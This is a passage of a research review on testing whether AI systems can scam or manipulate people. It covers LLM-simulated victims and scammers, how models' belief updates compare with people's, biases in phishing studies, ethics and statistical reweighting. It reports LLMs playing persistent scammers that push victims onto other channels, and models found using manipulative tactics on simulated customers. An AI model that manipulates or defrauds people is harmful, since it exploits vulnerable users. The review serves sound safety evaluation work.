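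In the scenario, the attacker contacts the victim on LinkedIn, posing as a recruiter, a journalist or someone who offers academic funding, and tries to obtain personal details, financial information or intellectual property. Kumarage and colleagues produced ten conversations for each type of victim in each of the nine combinations of role and information sought, for a total of 900 attacks. They also produced 450 harmless conversations for comparison.

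The attacker is also a language model, instructed to be aggressive and stealthy and never give up. Finding a model that will do this can be difficult. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) presents 3,201 invented text-message scam conversations. The researchers first tried Anthropic's Claude as the scammer, but it wouldn't play the role properly even when they explained the research, so they ran a Qwen model on their own computers instead.

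In SE-VSim, the attacker and victim models take turns for ten rounds, and each sees everything written so far. Two people and GPT-4o-mini then rated each attack as highly successful if the victim gave away sensitive information, and as partially successful if the victim gave nothing away but seemed to believe the attacker. Their ratings agreed well (kappa 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), which means they interpreted the conversations in much the same way, but doesn't show that a real person would have behaved like the simulated victim.

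### What the simulated scams found

In SE-VSim, attacks worked best on highly agreeable and highly conscientious victims. The result for agreeable victims may reflect the prompt more than how people behave, because a model told to play someone who is always willing to help will probably help.

The result for conscientiousness is harder to interpret. In reviewing earlier work, Kumarage and colleagues cite research linking low conscientiousness to risk. After finding the opposite, they cite other research in which conscientious people follow rules and obey apparent authority. Studies of real victims also disagree about this trait, so almost any result would have had some support. The prompt may also have contributed, since it describes conscientious victims as people who finish important tasks promptly, and a model could take that as a reason to answer every request.

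Kumarage and colleagues conclude that their simulation captures well-documented weaknesses, but they did not compare the simulated victims with real people of each personality type. They acknowledge that the simulation leaves out impulsivity, digital literacy and stressful circumstances.

*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation, with 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese. It covers ten types of fraud, taken from descriptions published by China's Ministry of Public Security. Each of eight models played both scammer and victim against every model, including itself. A conversation ended when the scam succeeded, when the victim recognised it or after ten turns. The scammer model reported the outcome, and two people checked it.

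The scam succeeded in only 4% to 5% of conversations, depending on the language. The victim recognised the scam in 33% to 38%, and 30% to 41% ran out of turns. The rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter, broke down, mainly because a model's safety rules stopped it from continuing. In both languages, more than 80% of the scammers tried to move the victim to another channel, as real romance-baiting workers do. Victims typically asked for proof, stalled or refused to leave official channels.

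Yuan and colleagues warn against treating the success rate as an estimate of how often real scams work. They excluded OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to write scam messages from the first turn. They also used a single generic victim, described as an ordinary user in a "potentially suspicious situation", which may have made the model respond more cautiously. They note that real susceptibility varies with age, financial literacy and technical experience, but they leave more varied victims to future work, so their simulation doesn't show who is most vulnerable.

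### Do models change their minds as people do?

Neither simulation tested its victims against people. Several other studies from 2026 did make such comparisons, though they looked at opinions and not scams.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark the replies that changed their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately.

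The models agreed only slightly with the real writers, with kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. They got 41% to 46% of their judgements wrong, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so averaging the answers of several models probably wouldn't fix the problem.

The wording of the task strongly affected some models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the writer, it accepted about 80% of the replies. When it predicted the writer's reaction as an outside observer, it judged that about 20% would work. In fact, half of them had worked. An evaluator could therefore make the same simulated victim look gullible or stubborn by rewording the prompt.

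The models also gave too little weight to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed people's minds 42% of the time, but the models accepted them 24% of the time on average. There were only about 60 of these replies, 1% of the sample, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

Chen and colleagues gave the models no personal details about the writers. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) included such details in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. Their 391 British participants gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, they read three Reddit comments and then gave their opinion again. Six models simulated each participant using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting opinion.

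Five of the six models showed no significant bias on average, but they made large errors about individuals. GPT-5 Mini had the most accurate average, only 0.01 points from the human average on a five-point scale, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its answers for individual people were wrong by an average of 0.82 points, the second-worst result.

All six models changed their opinions more often than people did, but their changes tended to be smaller. That difference matters for scams, where a few people lose a great deal and most lose nothing. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing also had almost no relation to people's rankings.

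The personal details barely helped the models. When Pohl and colleagues withheld demographic and personality information from three of them, accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall. The starting opinion mattered far more, and all six models failed when they had to guess it. In PUPPET, the experiment on hidden motives in everyday advice, Shen and colleagues similarly found that adding a person's profile clearly improved predictions of belief change for only one of four models.

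Some models' simulated participants were also affected by traits that seemed to make no difference to people. Agreeableness predicted how far Claude Opus 4.6's simulated participants changed their opinions, and ethnicity and qualifications predicted this for GPT-5.2's. Pohl and colleagues checked many traits against a loose threshold, so some of these links may be due to chance. If they are real, a simulation could show a vulnerability factor that doesn't exist in people.

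People also respond to what others around them think, but most models overreacted. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used 12 open models as "digital twins" of 341 people from an earlier experiment about immigration and about oil and fuel. Each twin rated a statement, saw other people's ratings and could then revise its own. Three rounds per person gave 1,023 comparisons for each model.

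The models generally changed their ratings more than people did. Among people, the correlation between how far their ratings were from others' and how much they then changed them was about 0.32. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and was 0.55 for Llama 3.2 3B. Using a model that conforms this readily as a simulated victim could overestimate how strongly fake testimonials or a chat group full of invented investors would influence people.

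Better models may reduce some of these errors. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) simulated an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without a credibility label from an AI. The label changed GPT-5.2's ratings by about as much as it changed people's, and the model's preference for headlines that favoured its own side was 86% as large as theirs. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B showed no such preference and greatly exaggerated the label's effect. But a stronger model isn't always a better simulator. In the study by Pohl and colleagues, GPT-5.2 made larger individual errors than Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model.

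Models also reproduce differences between groups less accurately than average effects. Hoq and Weninger cite research in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where an effect depends on something else, such as who the participant is. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) reports that 76% of main effects and 27% of interactions were reproduced, although the second figure is based on only 22 interactions, of which 6 were reproduced. Interactions are harder to replicate with people too, so some of the original findings may have been wrong. But effect modifiers are interactions, so a test of vulnerable groups depends most on the simulator reproducing these results correctly.

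### Why these errors matter more for victims

Many scams depend on fear, hope or affection, and a simulator that underestimates the effect of these emotions will make such scams look less dangerous than they are. A model can write that its character is panicking without reasoning any less clearly, whereas a frightened person may stop thinking about whether the caller is genuine.

Models have also learned a lot about scams, and their developers train them not to assist with fraud. Not knowing about a scam is the best-supported risk factor in people, but a prompt to play someone naive doesn't remove what a model has learned. The simulated victims who asked Yuan and colleagues' scammers for proof were doing what consumer advice recommends. Other models may err in the opposite direction by going along with whatever they read, as Gemini did when it played the writer. Evaluators therefore can't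 correct the results by adding a fixed amount to every compliance rate.

Real people also get tired and take shortcuts. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked 30 people and participants simulated by GPT-4o to edit article summaries. For an audience of children, the simulated participants' versions were almost twice as long as the people's. Some people showed signs of fatigue and simply deleted sentences. A tired person might agree to a scammer's request just to end the call, a reason that doesn't apply to a model.

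Language models may link believing a scammer too closely with paying one. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. Beliefs about climate change barely predicted whether the real participants took action (correlation 0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants. A simulator with the same fault would miss people who believe a caller but never pay, and job seekers who suspect a scam but pay because they need the work.

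Personas can also introduce stereotypes. If the prompt is only "lonely, 78", the model has to invent the rest of the person and may produce a trusting, confused pensioner. The evaluator could then conclude that age and loneliness make people vulnerable, when the simulation had only repeated a common belief. In studies of real victims, age matters much less, and the findings on loneliness conflict.

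None of these studies compared such a persona with real lonely 78-year-olds, so nobody knows how large this error would be. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) summarises earlier attempts to replicate experiments with models. In one attempt, which covered 70 survey experiments, accuracy was lower for under-represented groups. People in their eighties who rarely go online probably contribute little of the text that models learn from.

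### Checking a simulator against people

The best check is to replay a completed human experiment with simulated participants and compare the results.

1. Choose a study with an outcome close to the one of interest, and preferably with results that the model can't have seen in training. PUPPET's data are public, but they measure opinions. The Rush mock scam recorded what older people actually did, so it would be a better benchmark if researchers could get access to the individual records.
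2. Choose the model, prompt and scoring rules before looking at the human results. Give each simulated participant only what the researchers knew about the real person beforehand, including any starting opinion.
3. Simulate every condition, including the control, and compare the differences between conditions as well as the answers themselves.
4. Compare compliance in each subgroup as well as on average.
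5. Check that each factor raises or lowers compliance in the same direction as it does in people. A factor that makes no difference to people should make none in the simulation.
6. Repeat the test with a reworded prompt. If the results change a great deal, they depend too much on the wording to be trusted.

Li and Ji's results show why the third step is necessary. Their models predicted individual answers almost as well as two standard statistical methods fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of how much the climate messages changed those answers were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the error of the statistical methods. Switching to the prompt that produced the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. Realistic conversations are therefore weak evidence that a simulator can measure manipulation.

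To see why the fourth and fifth steps matter, suppose 1,000 people visit a fake online shop and a simulator predicts which of them will pay.

| Age | People | Real people who pay | Simulated people who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and over | 200 | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| Under 70 | 800 | 120 (15%) | 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 140 (14%) |

The simulator gets the overall rate exactly right, but it makes older people three times as likely to pay as younger people, when they are really a third less likely. A developer who relied on it might concentrate on protecting older users, although 120 of the 140 real victims are under 70.

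Checking subgroups requires far more human data than checking an average. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating simulations, cites the statistician Andrew Gelman's estimate that detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect takes 16 times as many participants as detecting the main effect. If 500 people are enough to show that a model persuades participants on average, it could take 8,000 to show that it persuades lonely participants more. Few experiments are that large, so a simulator's result for a subgroup may match or miss the human result by chance.

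Even a simulator that passes has been shown to work only for scams and people like those in the test. Accurate simulation of how victims respond to short calls from a supposed official would be little evidence that it can simulate the victim of a romance scam that lasts for months.

### Uses that don't depend on an accurate victim

Simulated victims are still useful for finding attacks to test on people. A developer could generate thousands of conversations, pick the most promising approaches and try harmless versions on volunteers. The simulator's mistakes matter less here because the final result comes from the volunteers. But the simulator may screen out emotional approaches that would work on people, so the developer should also test a random sample of the attacks it screened out.

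Simulated victims can also show whether a model *tries* to exploit a weakness, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests with invented customers. The exact rates of such attempts are less reliable, because Google DeepMind's researchers found more manipulative tactics with simulated users than with real ones.

Simulated conversations can also help developers build scam detectors. Kumarage and colleagues' detector correctly classified 81% of their conversations as malicious or harmless, compared with 68% for the best existing system they tested. However, its input included a description of the victim's personality, which a detector in real use would have to infer. A developer would need to test such a detector on real scam conversations before relying on it.

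## Why do study results differ from real-world susceptibility?

Using real people instead of simulated victims removes one source of error, but people may still behave differently in a study than at home. Two 2026 trials of AI-written phishing emails show how much results can differ.

For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. An AI tool looked up some of them online and wrote each of those people a personal email, and 54% of this group clicked the link. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial on 7,741 employees of a German university. Only 10% clicked on the AI-personalised emails.

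Differences between the emails explain some of this gap. Heiding's team used leading commercial models, and its volunteers had already said where they studied or worked and in what field. Czybik's team used open models on its own computers and started with only an email address.

Another difference is that the volunteers had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", whereas the employees had just received a message about phishing training that told them to delete anything suspicious. The volunteers were also more likely to click on ordinary phishing emails (12% did, compared with about 4% of employees), which suggests that they were readier to click on anything. However, that 12% was only three people in a group of about 25.

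Even within one trial, differences between the groups can affect the result. Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. However, personalised emails went only to people with information about them online, and most people who received generic emails had none. Among the recipients of generic emails who did have information online, roughly 6% clicked, so personalisation probably less than doubled the rate.

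### Who takes part

A flyer or a crowd-work website attracts people who have spare time and don't mind following a stranger's instructions. They may comply with a model's requests more readily than most people, which would make a study overstate susceptibility. But recruiting online misses people who rarely use the internet. In the Rush mock scam, Yu and colleagues had email addresses for only about a third of the participants. An email experiment would have left out the rest, and a website such as Prolific would probably have missed even more.

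Crowd-workers differ from many known scam victims. The PUPPET participants were decades younger on average than the mail scam victims DeLiema and colleagues studied, and most used AI often. None of the studies described here put both groups through the same test, so they don't show whether crowd-workers are harder to manipulate. Using chatbots regularly might teach people to notice manipulation, or to trust whatever a chatbot tells them. Crowd-workers who answer surveys for a few dollars may also be short of money, which raises the risk of falling for some scams.

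Researchers also exclude some people from their studies. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) had American workers on Prolific rate AI-written phishing messages, but excluded minors and "other vulnerable populations". Pehlivanoglu and colleagues sent people phishing emails for a month. They screened everyone over 55 for cognitive problems, and their whole sample had normal results. This kind of screening probably makes a study understate susceptibility within a conversation. In the Rush mock scam, people with dementia were more likely than others to convert once they spoke to the agent.

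Screening with cognitive tests can miss people whose thinking has begun to decline. *Practical judgment in aging* included older people who had noticed a decline in their own thinking that tests didn't confirm. People who knew them rated those who had noticed a decline as more socially vulnerable than those who hadn't. They may be at particular risk because they still manage their own affairs while their judgement slips, but the two groups did not differ significantly in scam susceptibility.

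### What participants know and whom they trust

People who know a study is about scams look for scams. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) tried to limit this problem by showing participants ten emails in a copy of a popular email program. An introductory page explained that genuine and fraudulent messages would arrive at random. But participants still had to decide whether each email was fraudulent, which few people do with every message at home.

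Even a vague description of the study may put people on guard. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 12 of the 108 older volunteers clicked, and the researchers think more might have clicked if they hadn't known they were in a study on emails. Czybik and colleagues also acknowledge that their briefing made employees more aware of phishing. Neither trial included people who received the emails without notice, so the size of this effect is unknown.

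Trust in the researchers probably has the opposite effect. A person who has signed a university's consent form can reasonably assume that the study won't put their savings at risk, so they have less reason to question a request. None of these experiments compared responses to the same request from a researcher and from a stranger, but workplace data provide limited evidence.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 imitation phishing emails that a large university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked saw a page of advice. People who engaged with this page had a stronger tendency to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a mistake without consequences makes people bolder, but people who read the advice may have differed in other ways.

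### Stakes, time and attention

Most studies ask for something small, and people agree to small requests more readily than to large ones. In the university's emails, the click rate was 12.5%, but only 3% of people submitted a username and password in the campaigns that asked for them. In the Rush mock scam, far fewer people gave digits from their Social Security number than gave any personal information. A test that ends with a click or a $1 decision therefore overstates how many people would hand over their savings in response to the same message. But a $1 bonus can't arouse the hope of a huge prize or the fear of arrest, so such a test also understates how much pressure a scammer can apply.

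Short studies understate cumulative risk. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation one imitation phishing email a month for eight months. In the first month 9.7% clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. This can happen without anyone becoming more gullible. If a person has a 10% chance of clicking on each email, their chance of clicking on at least one of eight is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. In a romance scam, trust also grows over the weeks, so the chance of complying with each request may increase.

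Participants in laboratory studies also pay more attention to messages than most people do at home. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), 115 students and staff dealt with emails in a laboratory, and an eye tracker recorded where many of them looked. Each of the four phishing emails fooled between 30% and 88% of participants. The least successful did about as well as the most successful of the ten emails in Ho and colleagues' trial, a message about holiday policy that 30.8% of recipients clicked on.

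Attention can't explain the whole gap, because the emails were different. But people can't fall for an email they never open, and where the system tracked opens, the university employees in Hydari and colleagues' data opened only about 35% of the test emails. Attention can also protect people. Hydari and colleagues cite research in which multitasking made people much worse at detecting phishing, so a study participant with nothing else to do may notice clues that a busy employee would miss.

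### What scammers do and researchers don't

Romance-baiting workers try to separate their targets from anyone who might raise doubts. Researchers don't isolate participants, so someone in a study that lasts for days can mention a strange request to a friend. This makes long studies understate the risk. Single-session studies may overstate the risk for people who would normally consult someone first, because participants usually have no chance to do so.

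Other people can help someone avoid a scam, as the Better Business Bureau survey suggested. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a 12-month workplace trial with more than 13,000 emails, used a design that made employees less likely to warn one another. This makes the test cleaner, but it weakens a protection that employees would have against a real attack.

Scammers also choose whom to pursue, whereas a study averages results across everyone who signs up. Suppose 5% of participants comply with a request, but 30% of lonely participants with savings do. A scammer who pursues only those people will have a success rate much closer to 30%.

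Selecting targets doesn't always help an attacker, however. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, people with the most information about them online were about half as likely to click on a personalised email as those with less. An attacker who targeted the people with the most information online would have done worse than one who chose at random.

| Difference from real life | Likely effect on measured susceptibility | Evidence |
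|---|---|---|
| Who volunteers | Unclear | Campus volunteers clicked more often than employees, but the emails differed, and many isolated people never take part |
| Who is screened out | Understates | People with dementia converted more often once they spoke to the Rush agent |
| Awareness of being studied | Understates when people suspect a scam test | Mostly researchers' judgement |
| Trust in the researchers | Overstates | Indirect, from repeat clicking after harmless mistakes |
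| Tiny stakes | Overstates compliance, but understates the pressure a scammer can apply | Fewer people complied with riskier requests |
| Short duration | Understates | The share who had ever clicked rose from 9.7% to 56% in eight months |
| Forced attention | Usually overstates | Much higher rates in a laboratory than in workplaces |
| No isolation from friends | Understates in long scams; a single session may overstate | Accounts from scam workers and victims |
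| No selection of targets | Understates for the people scammers pursue | Accounts from scam workers |

These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows their sizes well enough to correct a result for them. They matter less when researchers measure a model's effect instead of the overall rate of compliance. If suspicion lowers donations by the same amount among people who talk to a model and people who read information cards, the difference between the two groups does not change. Trust in the researchers could still bias the comparison, because participants may extend it to a chatbot the researchers provide, which would inflate the model's apparent effect.

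### Do ratings and laboratory tasks predict behaviour?

Many victims never report fraud, so researchers often measure susceptibility with questionnaires, as Leguizamon and colleagues point out. *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults* (Beach, Czaja and colleagues, 2020) used a test of six scam scenarios, including an investment, a sweepstake and a health product. People aged 60 and over rated each scenario's credibility from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 scored no points, 2 to 4 scored one, and 5 or more scored two, for a total between 0 and 12.

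In preliminary results from about 500 people, scores were higher among those with poorer memory and reasoning, lower financial literacy, or more loneliness or depression. The Rush mock scam partly supported the findings on cognition and financial literacy, but not those on loneliness and depression. Lonely people may find scams more credible without being more likely to act on them.

Every scenario was also a scam, so someone who believes nearly everything and someone who is bad at telling honest offers from dishonest ones could get the same high score. Including some honest offers would help separate them. People can also find an offer credible but not want it. *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults* (Beach, Czaja and colleagues, 2019) describes plans for three assessments over two years, which could show whether high scorers later lose more money.

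Some tests predict real events as well as opinions. In *Practical judgment in aging*, older people who scored higher on a test of everyday judgement were less likely to have fallen, or nearly fallen, for a scam, according to people who knew them. These reports are imperfect because victims may hide a loss from their families.

Laboratory phishing tasks are useful in a similarly limited way. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study, laboratory scores poorly predicted how individuals responded at home, but susceptibility rose with age in both settings. The laboratory task may therefore still be good enough to compare groups.

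Few studies directly compare people's behavior in the laboratory and in real life. A 2019 review, *SoK: A Comprehensive Reexamination of Phishing Research*, found only one that had run the same phishing experiment in both settings. The results were similar, although the researchers had not set out to compare the two.

### Why base rates matter

Half of the 40 emails in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' laboratory task were phishing. The share of phishing emails, or base rate, is far lower in most inboxes, which affects how suspicious it is reasonable to be.

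Suppose a person in a laboratory study sees 20 phishing emails and 20 safe ones, and flags 80% of the phishing emails and 20% of the safe ones. They flag 20 emails, 16 of them correctly. With the same level of suspicion, in an inbox of 1,000 emails that includes 5 phishing emails, they would flag 4 emails correctly and 199 wrongly. Anyone who had to investigate 203 emails to find 4 phishing emails would soon become less suspicious.

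Signal detection theory, which the researchers used to score the task, shows what this costs. It measures a person's ability to tell the two kinds of email apart as

*d′* = *z*(share of phishing emails caught) − *z*(share of safe emails wrongly suspected).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, where 50% becomes 0. The person in the example has a *d′* of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. If they become relaxed enough to suspect only 1% of safe emails, the second term changes to −2.33. Their ability is still 1.68, so the first term must be 1.68 − 2.33 = −0.65, which means they catch only 26% of phishing emails.

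| | Laboratory | Inbox, equally suspicious | Inbox, less suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 20 of 40 | 5 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 |
| Phishing emails caught | 16 (80%) | 4 (80%) | About 1 (26%) |
| False alarms | 4 | 199 | About 10 |

The same person misses 20% of phishing emails in the laboratory and 74% at home, with no change in their ability to recognise them. A study can therefore understate susceptibility when a high proportion of its emails are phishing. This high proportion may also help explain why laboratory scores predict behaviour so poorly, because *d′* measures how well a person tells phishing from legitimate emails and leaves out how suspicious they are in general.

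People may also be more suspicious of a chatbot in an experiment than in everyday use. Someone who has had 500 honest conversations with an assistant has little reason to doubt the next one, while a new participant may wonder what the researchers are really testing.

### What workplace trials can and can't show

Workplace trials avoid several of these problems, because employees receive the emails in their own inboxes during a normal working day and don't know which ones are tests. But the results depend heavily on the message. Click rates for Ho and colleagues' ten emails ranged from 1.8% to 30.8%. Even two emails about staff benefits had very different rates, 7.6% for one on choosing benefits and 30.8% for one on holiday policy.

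Anti-phishing training lowered the average click rate by only 1.7 percentage points. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) found similarly discouraging results in a trial with 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm. The results of a manipulation test with a single scenario may depend more on the scenario than on the participants.

Some people seem to remain more susceptible than others. In Hydari and colleagues' data, employees who clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. After statistical adjustments, the earlier click itself accounted for 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and Hydari and colleagues attribute most repeat clicking to stable differences between people. Still, four in five employees who clicked on one email did not click on the next, so a single test is a poor way to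 identify susceptible people.

These trials include no retired or unemployed people, and employees lose nothing by clicking. In both Ho's and Czybik's trials, the spam filter was also set to let the test emails through, which overstates how often a real attack would succeed.

### How ethical limits widen the gap

Many of these differences exist because researchers can't treat participants the way scammers treat victims. Still, the review boards that approve research on people have allowed quite different kinds of deception.

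The board at Rush University approved the mock scam without fresh consent because asking for it would have revealed the test. Participants had agreed to join a long-running study of ageing, but not to the mock scam. Yu and colleagues planned to explain the test to them afterwards and offer a talk on fraud. The pandemic disrupted this plan, and the debriefing was still under way when the paper appeared in September 2023, almost two years after the calls. Participants were nearly 86 on average, so some may have died before they were debriefed.

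Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress, which may have excluded some of the people romance scammers most want to target. The volunteers had consented to a week of texting but weren't told that one partner was an AI. The study's review board accepted that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, that disclosure would have ruined the experiment and that no design without deception could replace it. The team also set up keyword alerts, reviewed the chats twice a day and had rules for stopping a conversation. At the end, they explained the study to everyone and offered to delete their data. They reported no harm.

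Google DeepMind's internal committee, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Participants risked no more than small bonuses, and afterwards they had to watch a video, read an explanation and take a quiz on it. Of the three studies, the Rush study was the most realistic but gave participants the least say in what happened to them.

Workplace trials can skip much of this process. Ho and colleagues analysed tests that the healthcare organisation was already running, and the university's review board decided that work on existing, anonymous data did not count as research on human subjects. The employees knew that they would be tested, but not when. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), which included interviews with 25 employees, warns that such tests can still cause misunderstandings and overconfidence, and that security professionals see them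 as a possible source of conflict with staff.

There are strong reasons to exclude vulnerable people from tests that involve deception. A person with dementia may be unable to give valid consent or understand the debriefing. A lonely person could be badly hurt to learn that a week-long friendship was an experiment, and a past scam victim might feel ashamed all over again.

Excluding vulnerable adults from a study can protect them, but it also leaves their risk unmeasured. A company may still release a chatbot to them, and if it manipulated them, nobody would be there to monitor them, debrief them or record the result. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues call for studies of fraud victims and disadvantaged older people, whom they describe as severely understudied. How much exclusion protects people depends on the study's design. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* only rated messages that they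 knew were fictional, so excluding vulnerable adults probably spared them little harm. A blanket exclusion makes more sense for a study that deceives participants for a week than for a survey.

Safer methods can fill part of the gap. Researchers can test whether people comply with a harmless request, such as installing an ordinary app, without putting their savings at risk, but they can't tell from this how many would also send money. Former victims who are safe and well enough to take part can advise researchers on which approaches are realistic and which would be cruel. Gressel and colleagues based their texting plan partly on real victims' chats. Input from victims can improve a test, but it can't show how many people would comply.

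Experiments can also include known victims if they test a protection instead of a manipulation. *Fool Me Once* (Miller, 2024) presents one such trial, which tested a protective mailing to older victims of mail fraud. A chatbot company could similarly give a new safeguard to a random half of its users and check whether they suffer less harm than the rest, without exposing anyone to extra manipulation.

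Bank records show real losses, including those of people who would never join a study. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest looking for irregular transactions and using public records to find fraud that victims don't report. But a bank usually can't see what persuaded someone to pay, and a chatbot company can see the conversation but usually not the payment. Linking payments to conversations would show much more than either alone, but would require access to some of people's most private information.

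## Which people and factors should a manipulation test include?

A manipulation test should include enough of the people the model is most likely to harm, and who they are depends on the threat. A developer worried about romance scams needs lonely participants who might answer a stranger, while one worried about a biased investment assistant needs participants who know little about investing and ask chatbots for advice. Designing a test from the evidence on scams takes six steps.

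1. **Name the threat.** Write down who controls the model, what they want, how long the contact lasts and what would count as harm.
2. **Choose the closest type of scam.** If nothing comes close, as with political persuasion, scam research can't help much with the next step.
3. **List the factors that evidence supports for that type.** Note whether each one seems to affect replying, paying or both.
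4. **Recruit enough people with those factors.** A random sample usually contains too few.
5. **Measure each step from reply to action.** Include a control group, and report each step separately.
6. **Reweight the results.** Adjust them to match the people the threat would reach, who may differ greatly from the sample.

*When LLMs Manipulate*, a recent study, skipped some of these steps. Its 120 participants came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities, and all had used chatbots before. The researchers combined compliance, trust and emotional reactions into a single vulnerability score, so someone who got upset but refused could score as high as someone who calmly complied. The study's follow-up is worth copying, though. The researchers measured participants again after a day and after a week, and found that the effects of the manipulative messages had only partly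 faded.

### Reweighting to the people at risk

Suppose a test divides people into groups with different risks. The compliance rate to expect in any population is

expected compliance = Σ (group's share of the population × group's compliance rate),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the groups.

In a hypothetical example, 5% of the sample is high-risk and complies 20% of the time, while everyone else complies 2% of the time. Average compliance is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%. This average could falsely reassure a developer, because scammers choose whom to pursue. If half of their targets are high-risk, expected compliance is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%, nearly four times as high, even though the model is no more persuasive. Nobody knows the real share of high-risk targets, so researchers should report a range. Expected compliance is 6.5% if a quarter of targets are high-risk and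 15.5% if three-quarters are.

All these figures depend on the 20%, which a random sample measures badly. A sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 high-risk people. The 95% margin of error for a group is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the group's compliance rate and *n* is the number of people in it. For 50 people the margin is about 11 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Reducing it to 4 points takes about 384 high-risk people. A random sample would need nearly 7,700 participants to include that many, but researchers can instead recruit more high-risk people and fewer others.

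| | Random sample of 1,000 | High-risk people oversampled |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk participants | 50 | 384 |
| Other participants | 950 | 616 |
| Margin for high-risk people (20% comply) | ±11 points | ±4 points |
| Margin for scammers' targets (11% comply) | ±5.6 points | ±2.1 points |
| Margin for the general population (2.9% comply) | ±1.0 point | ±1.1 points |

With the same number of participants, oversampling makes the estimate for scammers' targets much more precise and hardly affects the precision of the estimate for the general population. These numbers are for people who talk to the manipulative model, and the control group needs to be about as large. If 10% of 384 high-risk people in the control group complied, the margin around the 10-point difference would be about 5 points.

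Medical researchers have worked out when such adjustments are valid. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, explain how to apply a trial's results to people who weren't in it. Researchers need outcomes only from the trial, and for everyone else they need only the relevant traits. This is useful for scams, because nobody can ethically run the experiment on scammers' real targets. But the method depends on several assumptions:

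- **Similar people respond similarly.** Participants must respond, on average, as people with the same traits outside the study would. The trial data can't confirm this.
- **No kind of person is missing.** If a test excludes people with dementia, weighting can't show how they would have responded.
- **Taking part doesn't change behaviour.** This is doubtful in a manipulation test, where people may be suspicious of the study or trust the researchers. Reweighting corrects for who takes part, not for how the study affects them.

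The methods also need data on individuals in the target population, as the review *Extending Inferences from Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (2024) points out. DeLiema and colleagues have publicly archived such data for one group of victims, from their survey of people who had paid mail scammers. In their main sample, 36% were financially fragile and 46% lived alone. These data could provide weights for a test about mail scams that target older Americans, but not for one about young cryptocurrency investors.

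Adjusting for several traits at once is harder. Five yes-or-no traits produce 32 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 averages about 31 people per combination, and some combinations may have none. Giving a few unusual participants very large weights can make the result unstable. In one simulation of a 200-person trial by Dahabreh and colleagues, simple weighting removed nearly all the bias but increased the variance about fifty-fold. Predicting outcomes from people's traits gave much more stable results, but this requires an accurate model of how the traits affect the outcome.

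Researchers can make the adjustment easier by running the test within a group they already have data on. In a heart surgery trial that Dahabreh and colleagues reanalysed, 780 of 2,099 eligible patients agreed to have their treatment chosen at random, and the researchers had the same medical details for those who declined. The Rush mock scam drew on a long-running study that had already measured people's cognition and finances. A manipulation test within such a study could show how people who agree to talk to a chatbot differ from those who refuse.

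### Risk factors and effect modifiers

High-risk people may comply more often without being more affected by the model. In a hypothetical test where people receive the same request from either a neutral model or a manipulative one, a risk factor is linked to higher compliance with both models, whereas an effect modifier changes the difference in compliance between them.

| | Neutral model | Manipulative model | Difference | Odds ratio |
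|---|---|---|---|---|
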